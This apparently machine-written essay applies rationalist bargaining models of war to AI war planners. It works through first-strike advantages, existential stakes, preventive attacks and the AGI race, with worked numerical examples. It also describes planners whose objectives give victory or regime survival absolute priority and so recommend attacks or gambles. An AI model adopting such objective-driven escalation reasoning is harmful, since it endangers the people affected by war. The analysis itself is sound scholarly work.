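# When rational restraint fails for AI war planners

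## Why a rational war planner usually holds back

An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes, ranks or selects military courses of action. The term covers both software that drafts options for a staff officer and a system with the authority to order an attack by itself. The United States is building the first kind. Its Department of War (2026) wants AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it). According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents give commanders options within seconds, and the commanders make every decision. Such software can still influence a war a good deal, because a commander in a hurry will pick from the options it has listed and ranked.

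War destroys things that both sides value, which is a well-known reason to expect a planner of either kind to recommend caution in a crisis. A planner that weighs losses against gains should therefore usually find that some settlement leaves its side better off than fighting would, and the planner on the other side should find the same. This restraint argument covers escalation as well as the outbreak of war. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one party regards as crossing a threshold, such as the first attack on an enemy's home territory. A side already at war still has to choose between escalating and making a deal that would spare both sides further destruction.

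### Fearon's puzzle

The argument comes from the study of wars between states. States keep fighting wars despite the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) set aside irrational leaders and leaders who start wars because other people will suffer the losses. He then asked why two governments that take the losses and risks seriously would ever fight each other.

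Fearon thought a good explanation of war has to identify what kept the two sides from agreeing beforehand. When a war ends, the two sides arrive at some outcome, such as a new border, after soldiers have died and cities have been wrecked. Both would have done better to agree on that border at the start, and both knew before the fighting began that it would do them some harm. Most historians explained many wars by saying that the leaders wanted them and saw war as a gamble worth taking despite the losses. That doesn't explain why the two sides failed to reach an agreement first. Scholars also routinely cite the absence of a world government, which explains why nobody stops a state from attacking but not why the state would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute.

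In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so a planner that only checked whether expected gains exceed expected costs would recommend it. But the two players together expect only $60 from fighting, while any agreement gives them $100. Any split that gives each player more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

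Here, a rational planner is one that compares an attack with the best settlement the other side would accept, even when the attack has a positive expected value.

Even professionals can miss this. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped bring bargaining theory into nuclear strategy, recalls in the 1980 preface to *The strategy of conflict* a visit from a former British defence minister. The visitor had known that enemies can have common interests, but had thought these were separate from the conflict itself. Schelling's book taught him that a conflict could be non-zero-sum at its core, meaning that one side's loss need not be the other side's gain. In the $100 example, dividing the money is zero-sum, since a dollar more for one player is a dollar less for the other, but both players lose by burning the $40.

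### The bargaining range

Fearon's general version replaces the $100 with a stake worth 1. Two states, A and B, can split it so that A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. It may help to think of x as the share of a disputed territory that A controls. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Each side pays for the war whether it wins or loses: A pays c_A and B pays c_B. What each side can expect from war is its chance of winning minus its cost:

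A: p − c_A

B: 1 − p − c_B

A prefers a split to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x being less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer peace for every x that satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so if fighting costs anything, there are deals that both sides prefer to war.

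The width of the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war does not depend on A's chance of winning. With even odds and war costs of 0.2 for each side, A's share can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range moves to between 0.5 and 0.9, and its width stays at 0.4. B gets worse terms from a stronger A but still prefers them to a war it would probably lose.

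The cost c is the ratio of the damage from war to the value of the stake, meaning whatever the war is about. Two states with little to gain from beating each other have a large c even if neither expects to suffer much. A value of 0.2 means a state would give up a fifth of the stake to avoid fighting.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he thought was especially strong. One is that there is a true probability that A would win, which rational states recognise even when their estimates of it differ. Another is that states don't enjoy gambling with the stake, so they like getting half of it for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Fearon compared a leader who prefers the coin toss to a compulsive gambler, and could think of only one possible example, Hitler. States that dislike risk have a wider range of deals they would prefer to war, and would have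 some even if war cost nothing.

The remaining assumption is that the stake can be divided finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. A throne is the classic exception, since only one prince can sit on it. Fearon doubted that many disputes are like this. States can pay each other, or trade a concession on one issue for one on another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts they could not share. Fearon suspected that when states treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the issue.

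This derivation does not depend on the bargainers being human. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same model to a conflict in which AI systems are one of the parties, and argues that the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they play. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, provides a little experimental support from a much simpler setting, where language models attacked more often when a third player joined and less often when players could exchange messages. Goldstein also models the losses from war differently from Fearon. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction of the stake, so only the winner bears the loss. A war at even odds that destroys a fifth of the stake is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. In Fearon's version, each side loses 0.2 regardless of the result, so the war is worth 0.5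 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each. Both versions leave a range of deals that both sides would accept.

### Adding first strikes

In many real confrontations, unlike those considered so far, it matters who attacks first. Fearon illustrated the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than have a gunfight. An agreement not to shoot would suit them both, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it.

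To put this into the model, let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p_s its chance if B does. The gap between them, p_f − p_s, is the first-strike advantage. A will now keep to a split only if its share is at least what a surprise attack would bring, which is p_f − c_A. B wins with probability 1 − p_s when B strikes first, so B will keep to the split only if 1 − x is at least 1 − p_s − c_B. In terms of A's share, the two conditions are

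p_f − c_A ≤ x ≤ p_s + c_B.

Some x can satisfy both only if the left-hand side is no greater than the right-hand side, that is, if

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

Peace can hold, in other words, as long as the first-strike advantage is no larger than the two sides' costs added together.

Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, each win 60% of the time when they attack first (p_f = 0.6) and 40% of the time when they are attacked first (p_s = 0.4), and war costs each of them 0.2. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to either state. Each side therefore needs at least 0.4 of the stake, and any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps the peace. The first-strike advantage is 0.2 and the combined costs are 0.4, so the inequality holds with 0.2 to spare. These numbers are hypothetical and serve to show what happens when one of them changes.

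If striking first made no difference and the odds were even, the range would run from 0.3 to 0.7, so a fairly modest first-strike advantage has cut it in half. A would rather have a split that gives it 0.35 than a war in which both sides attack at the same moment, which is worth 0.3 to A. But A can get 0.4 by attacking without warning, and B knows it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it. The two sides cannot both go first, so even when the first-strike advantage is so large that no split satisfies the inequality, there are still deals that both prefer to war. These deals fail because no one can enforce them.

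The term p_f − p_s covers only an improvement in the attacker's odds. "Offensive advantage" can also mean other things, which Fearon showed have different effects. If attacking just takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows, but this kind of commitment problem doesn't arise. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate less likely, war becomes riskier, and cautious states may have more reason to settle.

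A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it expects the enemy to strike very soon. In a preventive attack, the state expects the enemy to become stronger later and prefers to fight now. Preventive attacks also involve a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot bind itself to today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The political scientist Robert Powell later built a general theory of war around such shifts in power.

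Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from an action by convincing it that it would lose more than it gains. In the model, B can do this in two ways. It can threaten retaliation, which raises A's cost of war. If c_A rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a surprise attack is worth only 0.3 to A, so A will settle for that much. B can also improve its defences. If these reduce A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.6 to 0.5 while c_A stays at 0.2, the least A will accept is again 0.3.

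### What the argument takes for granted

The historical record loosely fits the argument for restraint. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague think tank HCSS, counts more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of which involved no violence. States presumably settle a higher share of all their disputes without force, because a count of crises leaves out disputes that never became crises. But a peaceful ending does not prove that a government weighed the likely results of fighting, since governments also back down because they lose their nerve or lose office.

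More than half of those crises did involve violence. Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational states, besides commitment problems, is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain by exaggerating them. In the $100 example, A and B know each other's odds and costs. If both were instead sure of winning, each would hold out for $80, and no division could satisfy them. More capable AI may not remove this problem by default, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), because the cause is the bargainers' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

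The restraint argument still depends on five premises. Each corresponds to a number, and the following sections vary these numbers to show when the bargaining range closes.

| Premise | Number in the model | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each side counts its own losses | Loss weight, w | 1 |
| War is costly relative to the stake | Cost of war, c | 0.2 for each side |
| Striking first helps only a little | First-strike advantage, p_f − p_s | 0.2 |
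| Both sides can be trusted to keep a deal | Expected change in the odds of winning | 0 |
| The adversary responds to incentives | Suspicion, q | 0 |

The loss weight w is the extent to which a planner's objective includes losses on its own side, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Strictly, the planner's choice depends on w × c rather than c alone. Fearon could leave w out because he assumed that governments give full weight to their own losses, whereas the designers of a planning system have to put those losses into its objective, explicitly or through training.

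The fourth premise is listed separately because a deal that is safe today may not be safe next year. If the odds of winning don't change, neither side will later be able to demand more than the deal gives it, so a split that satisfies both now will keep satisfying them.

Suspicion, q, is the probability a planner assigns to the adversary, B, attacking regardless of any offer or threat. At q = 0, the planner expects B to accept any split that B prefers to war, so it expects a concession to prevent war.

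## When losing would mean destruction or permanent defeat

The bargaining model measures the damage from war as a fraction of the stake, so the same damage counts for less when the stake is larger. This is one reason to expect states to fight when they think they have everything to lose. But "everything to lose" can mean two different things. A stake is existential if the loser of a war would cease to exist or to govern itself, and winner-take-all if the two sides cannot share it. Two states that both claim a holy site may be unable to share it, but the loser's country would remain intact. A state that fears conquest can sometimes survive by giving up a province.

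### When the stake outgrows the cost

In the running example, two evenly matched states each win 60% of the time when they attack first, and war costs each of them 0.2. Suppose the stake grows from 1 to 2.5 while the damage stays the same. Each side's cost of war, c, falls to 0.2 / 2.5 = 0.08 of the stake, so a surprise attack is worth 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 of the stake. Each side therefore wants at least 52%, and no division can give them both that much.

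| Size of the stake | Cost of war, c, for each side | A's share in a lasting deal, with a first-strike advantage of 0.2 | A's share in a lasting deal, with no first-strike advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | exactly 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | none | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.02 | none | 0.48 to 0.52 |

With no first-strike advantage, a deal exists however large the stake becomes. At a stake of 10, the range of acceptable deals covers only 4% of the stake, but that is still 0.4, the total damage from the war. The value of striking first, however, grows with the stake. An extra 20 percentage points of winning chances is worth 0.2 when the stake is 1 and 2 when the stake is 10, while the damage that might deter an attack stays at 0.4. High stakes therefore rule out a deal only in combination with something else, such as a first-strike advantage.

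Restraint can also fail without a first-strike advantage. At a stake of 10, it fails if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 104%, for example if A thinks it would win 53% of the time and B thinks it would win 52%. At a stake of 1, the estimates would have to add up to more than 140%.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, found a similar threshold in a model where war is a series of battles. Each battle uses up resources and has some chance, h, of making one side collapse. If only one side attacks, the side taken by surprise bears all of that risk. Let T be the number of battles that the prize and both sides' resources could pay for. Even if both sides can threaten to fight to the end, war is certain when

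h² × (T − 1) + (1 − h)^T > 1.

If h is 0.5, the left-hand side is about 0.81 for four battles and 1.03 for five. So peace can hold if everything the two sides own and want is worth four battles, but it fails if it is worth five. Peace is harder still because threats to fight to the end are hard to believe when both sides would rather settle partway through. But fighting destroys resources, so T falls as the war goes on and a settlement can become possible. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 (64%) as ending short of total military victory.

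In the calculations so far, the two sides had to divide the whole stake. Survival is usually different, because both sides already have it and both can keep it. Suppose the states dispute a territory worth 1, and each also values its own survival at 4, which it loses only if it loses a war. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.8 to A. Peace is worth at least 4, even if A gives up the entire territory, so the risk to its survival makes A far more willing to settle.

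Now suppose each government believes that it can survive only if the other is gone. Survival is then part of the stake, which is 5, and c falls to 0.04. Each side wants at least 56%, so no deal can satisfy both. Whether an existential stake favours peace or war therefore depends on whether the planner thinks both sides can survive a settlement.

### Prizes that cannot be shared

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle explain a war between rational states, though he doubted that such prizes were common. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that indivisibility could not explain such a war, because war is itself a way of allocating an indivisible prize. Each side has some probability of winning the prize, and both suffer losses in the fighting. A lottery could give each side the same probability of winning without the destruction, so both should prefer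 it.

In the running example, a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each side, and even a surprise attack is worth only 0.4, so both sides would agree to the toss before it happens.

After the coin toss, the loser has nothing, but a surprise attack would still be worth 0.4 to it. Unless someone can enforce the result, the loser will attack, and the winner knows this before agreeing to the toss. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the losing party can go to court anyway. The loser of the toss would accept the result voluntarily only if war lowered its payoff by at least 0.6, three times as much as in the example.

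Powell concludes that the obstacle is a commitment problem. He says the same about states that enjoy gambling with the stake, since they too would do better with a lottery that avoided the losses of war. Other scholars he cites put more weight on indivisibility. Ron Hassner studied disputes over sacred places, and Stacie Goddard argued that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim. Their work may well explain why some bargaining is so hard, but it doesn't show that no agreement would be better than war. If Powell is right, a guarantor who can enforce a result will sometimes achieve more than a mediator looking for a way to divide the prize.

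The designers of an AI war planner can also create an indivisible stake by accident. If the objective awards 1 point for holding an island and 0 for every other outcome, the planner will score shared administration of the island as a defeat. It then has no reason to propose dividing the island, even if division is possible.

Powell also tests the basic bargaining model against the approach of the Second World War. In the model, a state that knows what its adversary will accept always prefers to concede it, however much that is, because conceding avoids the losses of war. But in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister about Hitler's wish to annex land in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Uncertainty about what Hitler wanted cannot fully explain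 the war, since removing much of it made war more likely. Britain also needed a deal that Hitler would keep, and by then its government had watched him occupy what was left of Czechoslovakia.

### What changes when the loser disappears

States that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to hold back, because the victim of an attack today can retaliate tomorrow. A victim that no longer exists cannot. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, showed that this can reverse the usual effect of a long future. In their model, two sides compete for a prize in every period and have to pay for arms in every period too. If they fight, part of that period's prize goes to waste, but the winner eliminates the loser and never has to arm again. Fighting pays when the chance of another period is greater than

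D / (E + D),

where D is the value that fighting destroys and E is what the two sides together spend on arms each period. The more likely they are to meet again, the more the winner saves by getting rid of its rival now.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs of students competed for 100 points a round. Each student spent 30 points on arms, and fighting destroyed another 30. If either student chose to fight, both had to, and a random draw picked the winner. With these values, theory predicted fighting when the chance of another round was above 30 / (60 + 30), or one in three.

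| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both settle | Expected points each if they fight | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

The students mostly followed the incentives, although they still chose to fight over a quarter of the time when there were no later rounds and fighting lowered their expected earnings. They were playing for about $30 each, and a settlement in the first round automatically held in all later rounds, so nobody had to worry about betrayal. The results show that people can grasp the logic of eliminating a rival, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a government would act on it. Tingley, a political scientist at Harvard, also found that a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes in a laboratory game where the players' bargaining strength changed over time.

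Elimination alone is not enough to cause war in this model. If arms cost nothing, E is zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so fighting is never worthwhile. The winner gains by no longer having to arm against its rival. Two states could get the same saving by disarming, but each would then need to be able to punish the other for cheating, and an eliminated state can't punish anyone. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) had already pointed out in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that a state that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage over its opponent.

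President Eisenhower considered this kind of reasoning in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes. He worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government might have to ask whether it had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate." The United States went on paying for deterrence instead.

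A state that destroys a rival may escape retaliation, but it will find it harder to escape its reputation among other states, which may arm or form alliances against it. Their reaction is a drawback of war that a two-player model leaves out. It stops mattering only if victory over one rival brings dominance over everyone, which some people say the winner of a race to build advanced AI would gain.

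### Gambling when defeat is already likely

Suppose A is losing a war and the enemy will annex it if it stops fighting, so stopping is worth 0. If A fights on, it has a 10% chance of recovering and winning the whole stake, but it will suffer further losses equal to 0.2 of the stake. Fighting on is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so A should surrender. If the stake is 2.5 times as large and the losses are the same, they equal only 0.08 of the stake. Fighting on is then worth 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02, so A should continue even though it has a 90% chance of losing.

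The enemy can change this calculation by offering terms. Even an offer that leaves A with 5% of the stake, such as limited self-government, is worth more to A than the gamble, provided A believes the enemy will honour it. If the enemy demands unconditional surrender, A would keep nothing by stopping.

Governments can face this choice even when their countries do not. Suppose the enemy offers A 30% of the original stake, but A's leaders will fall from power after any defeat. The country should take the 30%, but the leaders get nothing from the settlement and have a 10% chance of staying in office if they continue. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats this as a delegation problem, where citizens must rely on a head of state who knows more about a foreign intervention than they do. "Gambling for resurrection" means continuing a failing war because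 only a reversal can save the leader.

Leaders can have a similar motive before a war starts. In one of Powell's models, the ruling faction shares the state's resources with a rival faction, and winning a war improves its chances of staying in power. Suppose it gets 90% of the resources while it rules and 10% if the rival takes over. Its chance of staying in power is 50% if it settles and 90% if it wins a war. Each country is equally likely to win, and the war would destroy a fifth of the stake. The country as a whole would be better off with any settlement that gives it more than 40% of the stake, but the ruling faction would prefer war unless the country got at least about 66%. The other state would rather fight than concede more than 60%. Any settlement that gave the first country between 40% and 60% would leave both countries better off than war, but its ruling faction would reject it.

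How often leaders gamble like this seems to depend on what defeat would do to them. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) compared types of government using statistics and case studies of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. He argued that democracies tend to leave losing wars quickly to appease the public, and that dictators do so to avoid being overthrown. Mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it, were the most likely to continue. Their leaders saw little additional risk in fighting on. Prorok (2013) argued similarly that in civil wars, leaders whose supporters blame them for starting the war have the strongest reason to prolong it.

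Leaders who are losing a war can sometimes find an alternative to fighting on. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing the foreign minister shortened wars that ended in defeat, which suggests a leader may be able to concede by letting a minister take the blame. They did not test whether these leaders then escaped punishment.

An AI war planner has no political position of its own to protect, but its objective may be to keep a government in power. It could then recommend a gamble that helps the government but would be terrible for the country. A fixed end date can also make waiting look like defeat, as Kenneth Payne's simulations of nuclear crises with language models illustrate.

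### Objectives that put victory above everything

The calculations so far gave victory a finite value. Suppose an AI war planner's designers or commanders tell it to win no matter what. One way to represent this is to let the value of victory grow without limit. The cost of war as a fraction of the stake then approaches zero, and any first-strike advantage, however small, rules out a deal.

Another way is to give victory absolute priority. The planner compares plans by their chance of victory and considers losses only to break ties. If one plan wins 60% of the time and loses 10,000 lives, and another wins 60.1% of the time and loses a million, the planner picks the second. A planner that traded lives against victory at a fixed rate would do the same only if it valued victory at more than 990 million lives. The loss weight w can be 1 in both cases, since the planner may record every death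 on its own side accurately and still let no number of deaths outweigh a better chance of victory.

Standard expected utility theory rules out absolute priorities by assuming that a small enough chance of a worse outcome is always worth accepting for some gain. Designers of a planning system don't have to follow that assumption. A system that sorts plans by probability of success and shows casualties in the next column violates it if the commander always takes the top plan.

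The planner's choice also depends on which goal has absolute priority. If that goal is its state's survival, the planner may be very cautious. If losing means destruction in the running example, attacking gives A a 60% chance of surviving. If A waits, it survives for certain when B holds back and 40% of the time when B attacks. Waiting is therefore better unless the planner thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to attack. A planner that gives absolute priority to defeating B will attack at once, because waiting does not defeat B.

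### Does mutual destruction restore restraint?

High stakes closed the bargaining range only because the damage from war stayed fixed while the stake grew. Nuclear weapons make that assumption doubtful. If both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike (a second-strike capability), the attacker may lose everything it hoped to protect. If it does, the damage is at least as large as the stake, so c is at least 1. With c = 1, a surprise attack that wins 60% of the time is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is worse for A than any settlement, including one that gives it nothing. Placing a higher value on survival doesn't strengthen the case for attacking, because the loss from being destroyed grows by the same amount.

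Conventional wars can also become more destructive as the stakes rise, since states that care more about the outcome usually bring more weapons. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises an earlier version of McBride and Skaperdas's work, along with most other models of this kind, for assuming that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily both sides arm. This assumption affects how much room for cooperation the models predict, because some wars that look worthwhile in them would not be if additional arms make war more destructive.

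This seems to me the best reply to the claim that existential stakes make war rational, but it applies most clearly to a deliberate, all-out attack. A state can also take a step that only risks nuclear war. Suppose A would lose 0.5 by backing down in a crisis and 10 in a nuclear war. If B will back down unless the crisis gets out of control, A does better by standing firm as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 0.5 / 10, or 5%. If A has three times as much to lose by backing down, the limit rises to 15%. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, analysed crises as contests of nerve and found the same general pattern, in which more resolved states take greater risks of escalation and do better in the conflict. They warn that this may be too simple, because states in a crisis use limited military capabilities that change both the risk of escalation and the political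 outcome.

The reply also holds only if a planner has something left to lose. If a nuclear-armed government expects a conventional defeat to end its rule and cares about little else, the threat of retaliation adds almost nothing to what it already expects to suffer. To keep deterring that government, an adversary has to make sure it could lose the war and stay in power.

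## When a rival is expected to gain a lasting advantage

A state that would probably win a war today may expect to lose one in five years, once its rival has rearmed or developed a new weapon. Since the rival cannot bind itself to keep terms agreed today, a planner for the stronger state may recommend a preventive attack. Whether the planner should do so depends on how far and how fast the balance of power is about to change.

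### Why the rising side's promises are worth little

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and value both periods equally. Each side loses 0.2 if they fight, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps both prizes. A would win a war 90% of the time in the first period but only 20% in the second. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 to A.

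B can offer A the whole of the first prize to prevent an attack, but it can't credibly promise much of the second. By then B would win a war 80% of the time, so fighting would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to B. B would not accept less than that, which leaves at most 0.4 for A. A can therefore get no more than 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from peace, so it attacks.

B expects 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 from war. Both sides would do better if A took the first prize and 70% of the second, which would give A 1.7 and B 0.3. But A cannot trust B to settle for 0.3 in the second period, when B could expect twice that from a war.

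A would attack only if it were strong now and expected a steep decline. It would hold back if its chance of winning now were below 80%, or if it expected its later chance to stay above 40%.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. He calls the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each could secure by fighting in period t, and δ is the weight both states put on the next period relative to this one. B here stands for the total value of all present and future prizes, not for state B. Bargaining breaks down if

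δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side is how much stronger the rising state grows over one period, and the right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting. The condition follows from what the rising state can credibly offer, which is all of today's prize plus whatever it could not take by force tomorrow. If the declining state can get more than that by fighting now, it will fight. In the example, the rising state's payoff from war grows from 0 to 0.6, while the two states save only 0.4 by not fighting.

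For very patient states, Powell's condition for the declining state to attack simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of all the prizes that war destroys and Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prizes, the declining state attacks when the jump is more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

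For a less patient state, the expected shift in power must be larger to make a preventive attack rational. If each period counts for half as much as the one before and the rising state starts with a 10% chance of winning, that chance must rise by more than 60 percentage points. An AI war planner with a long horizon is therefore more likely to recommend a preventive attack than one that gives weight mainly to the next few years.

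Concessions can shift the military balance, as when two states bargain over high ground that gives its owner an advantage in war. Fearon found that states can still avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one changes the odds of winning only slightly. The danger arises when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. When Powell assumed that war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prizes, the change also had to be fairly large, at least d / (1 − d), to make war certain.

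Historians have used shifting power to explain several attacks. Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the argument that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. But a shift in power does not always lead to war. A rising state that profits from trade with its rival may have little wish to renegotiate, and the declining state may know that.

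### How AI could produce such a shift

A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals. The usual argument that AI could provide one is that once a developer has automated AI research, its systems can build better systems, which speed up the research further. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small initial lead could widen in this way. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.) The leading state could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects, outgrow their economies and build weapons they could not match.

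Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that outperforms humans at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring advantages including irresistible military and cyber power, defences that could stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics.

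The longer a rival's advantage is expected to last, the lower the chance of winning at which the other side would attack. Suppose A will have no chance of winning from the second period onwards. With two prizes, one in each period, A attacks if its chance of winning now is above 70%. With ten prizes over ten periods, the threshold falls to 14%, because victory would bring all ten and peace would bring little beyond the first. These figures assume that the damage to each side stays at 0.2 however many prizes are at stake. If it were a fifth of all ten prizes, A would need a chance above 50%. The figures also assume that winning ends B's rise for good. An attack that delays B's AI programme by a year gives A time to catch up, which is worth much less.

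Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that AI will produce a sudden shift. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and manufacturing would still take time. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the gaps between the leading states to be too short to exploit. They also expect that a state in the lead won't be sure how far ahead it is. Fearon argues in the same volume that AI would not end nuclear deterrence.

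Slow progress would give a lagging state more time to catch up or find allies. But if the state can do neither, a gradual shift does little to reassure a patient planner, because that planner compares a war now with decades of weakness. Mazarr's argument is therefore most reassuring if the rival's lead is temporary as well as slow to develop.

Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the leading state could make a binding promise not to abuse its advantage once no one could punish it. One possibility is to build the promise into the AI itself. The United States, for example, could train its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. A rival would need some way to check that the safeguard worked, and the United States may not want to restrict itself so much. Delaney also notes that a state with a decisive advantage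 might decide that subduing its rivals was not worth the trouble. Its rivals would then be relying on its goodwill, however.

### When countries would slow down

A leading state could reassure its rivals by developing AI more slowly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when two countries would choose to do this. In their RAND model, each country either develops AGI carefully or accelerates by putting less effort into safety. The country that develops it first gets a payoff F, and the other gets S. They have equal chances of being first if they go at the same speed, but if only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both payoffs also fall by K, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

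If the other country is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. It pays to accelerate if

(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > K.

If the other country is already accelerating, both will bear K anyway. Slowing down alone then only reduces a country's chance of coming first, so mutual acceleration is always stable.

Suppose F is 10, S is 2 and x is 0.2. Accelerating against a careful rival gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If K is 2, both countries accelerate and expect 4 each, although they would expect 6 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If K is 3, neither country gains by accelerating against a careful rival. Each still accelerates if it expects the other to, so they have to coordinate.

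Abraham and colleagues also considered a race over many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and R the extra return per round from staying careful instead of accelerating alone. If each country picks one speed and sticks to it, mutual care is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(F − S) − K] < R.

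In the example with K = 2, R has to exceed 0.04 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 3.6 when the chance is 90%. So if accelerating leaves a country better off in a single round, cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but this deters less when few rounds remain. R may well be negative in practice, since a country that accelerates can usually expect better products sooner.

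The threat also requires some way to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe think verification will be very difficult, because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to algorithms and data that states want to keep secret. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the risks and rewards. If a government thinks its rival underestimates the danger, it has less reason to expect the rival to show restraint.

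Neither country can attack the other in this model, but Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, let the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation gave the highest economic growth, but each country had a stronger incentive to sabotage the other. The rivalry got worse when Root added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike. Shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could create conditions for cooperation. In both RAND models, cooperation depends on the two governments seeing a common danger that outweighs the benefit of being first.

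### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Sabotage could also work as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a system they called mutual assured AI malfunction, a reference to mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project, using methods that range from secretly degrading a model's training to physically damaging infrastructure. The threat is meant to keep any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would behave this way anyway, and that the system is worth strengthening.

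Sabotage can be attractive when war is not, because the saboteur only has to stop the balance from shifting. In the two-period example, if A's chance of winning stays at 90%, the most it can get in the second period is 1 instead of 0.4. An operation with a 50% chance of keeping it at 90% is worth up to 0.3 to A if B does not retaliate. Such an operation might fail without leading to war, or it might start one.

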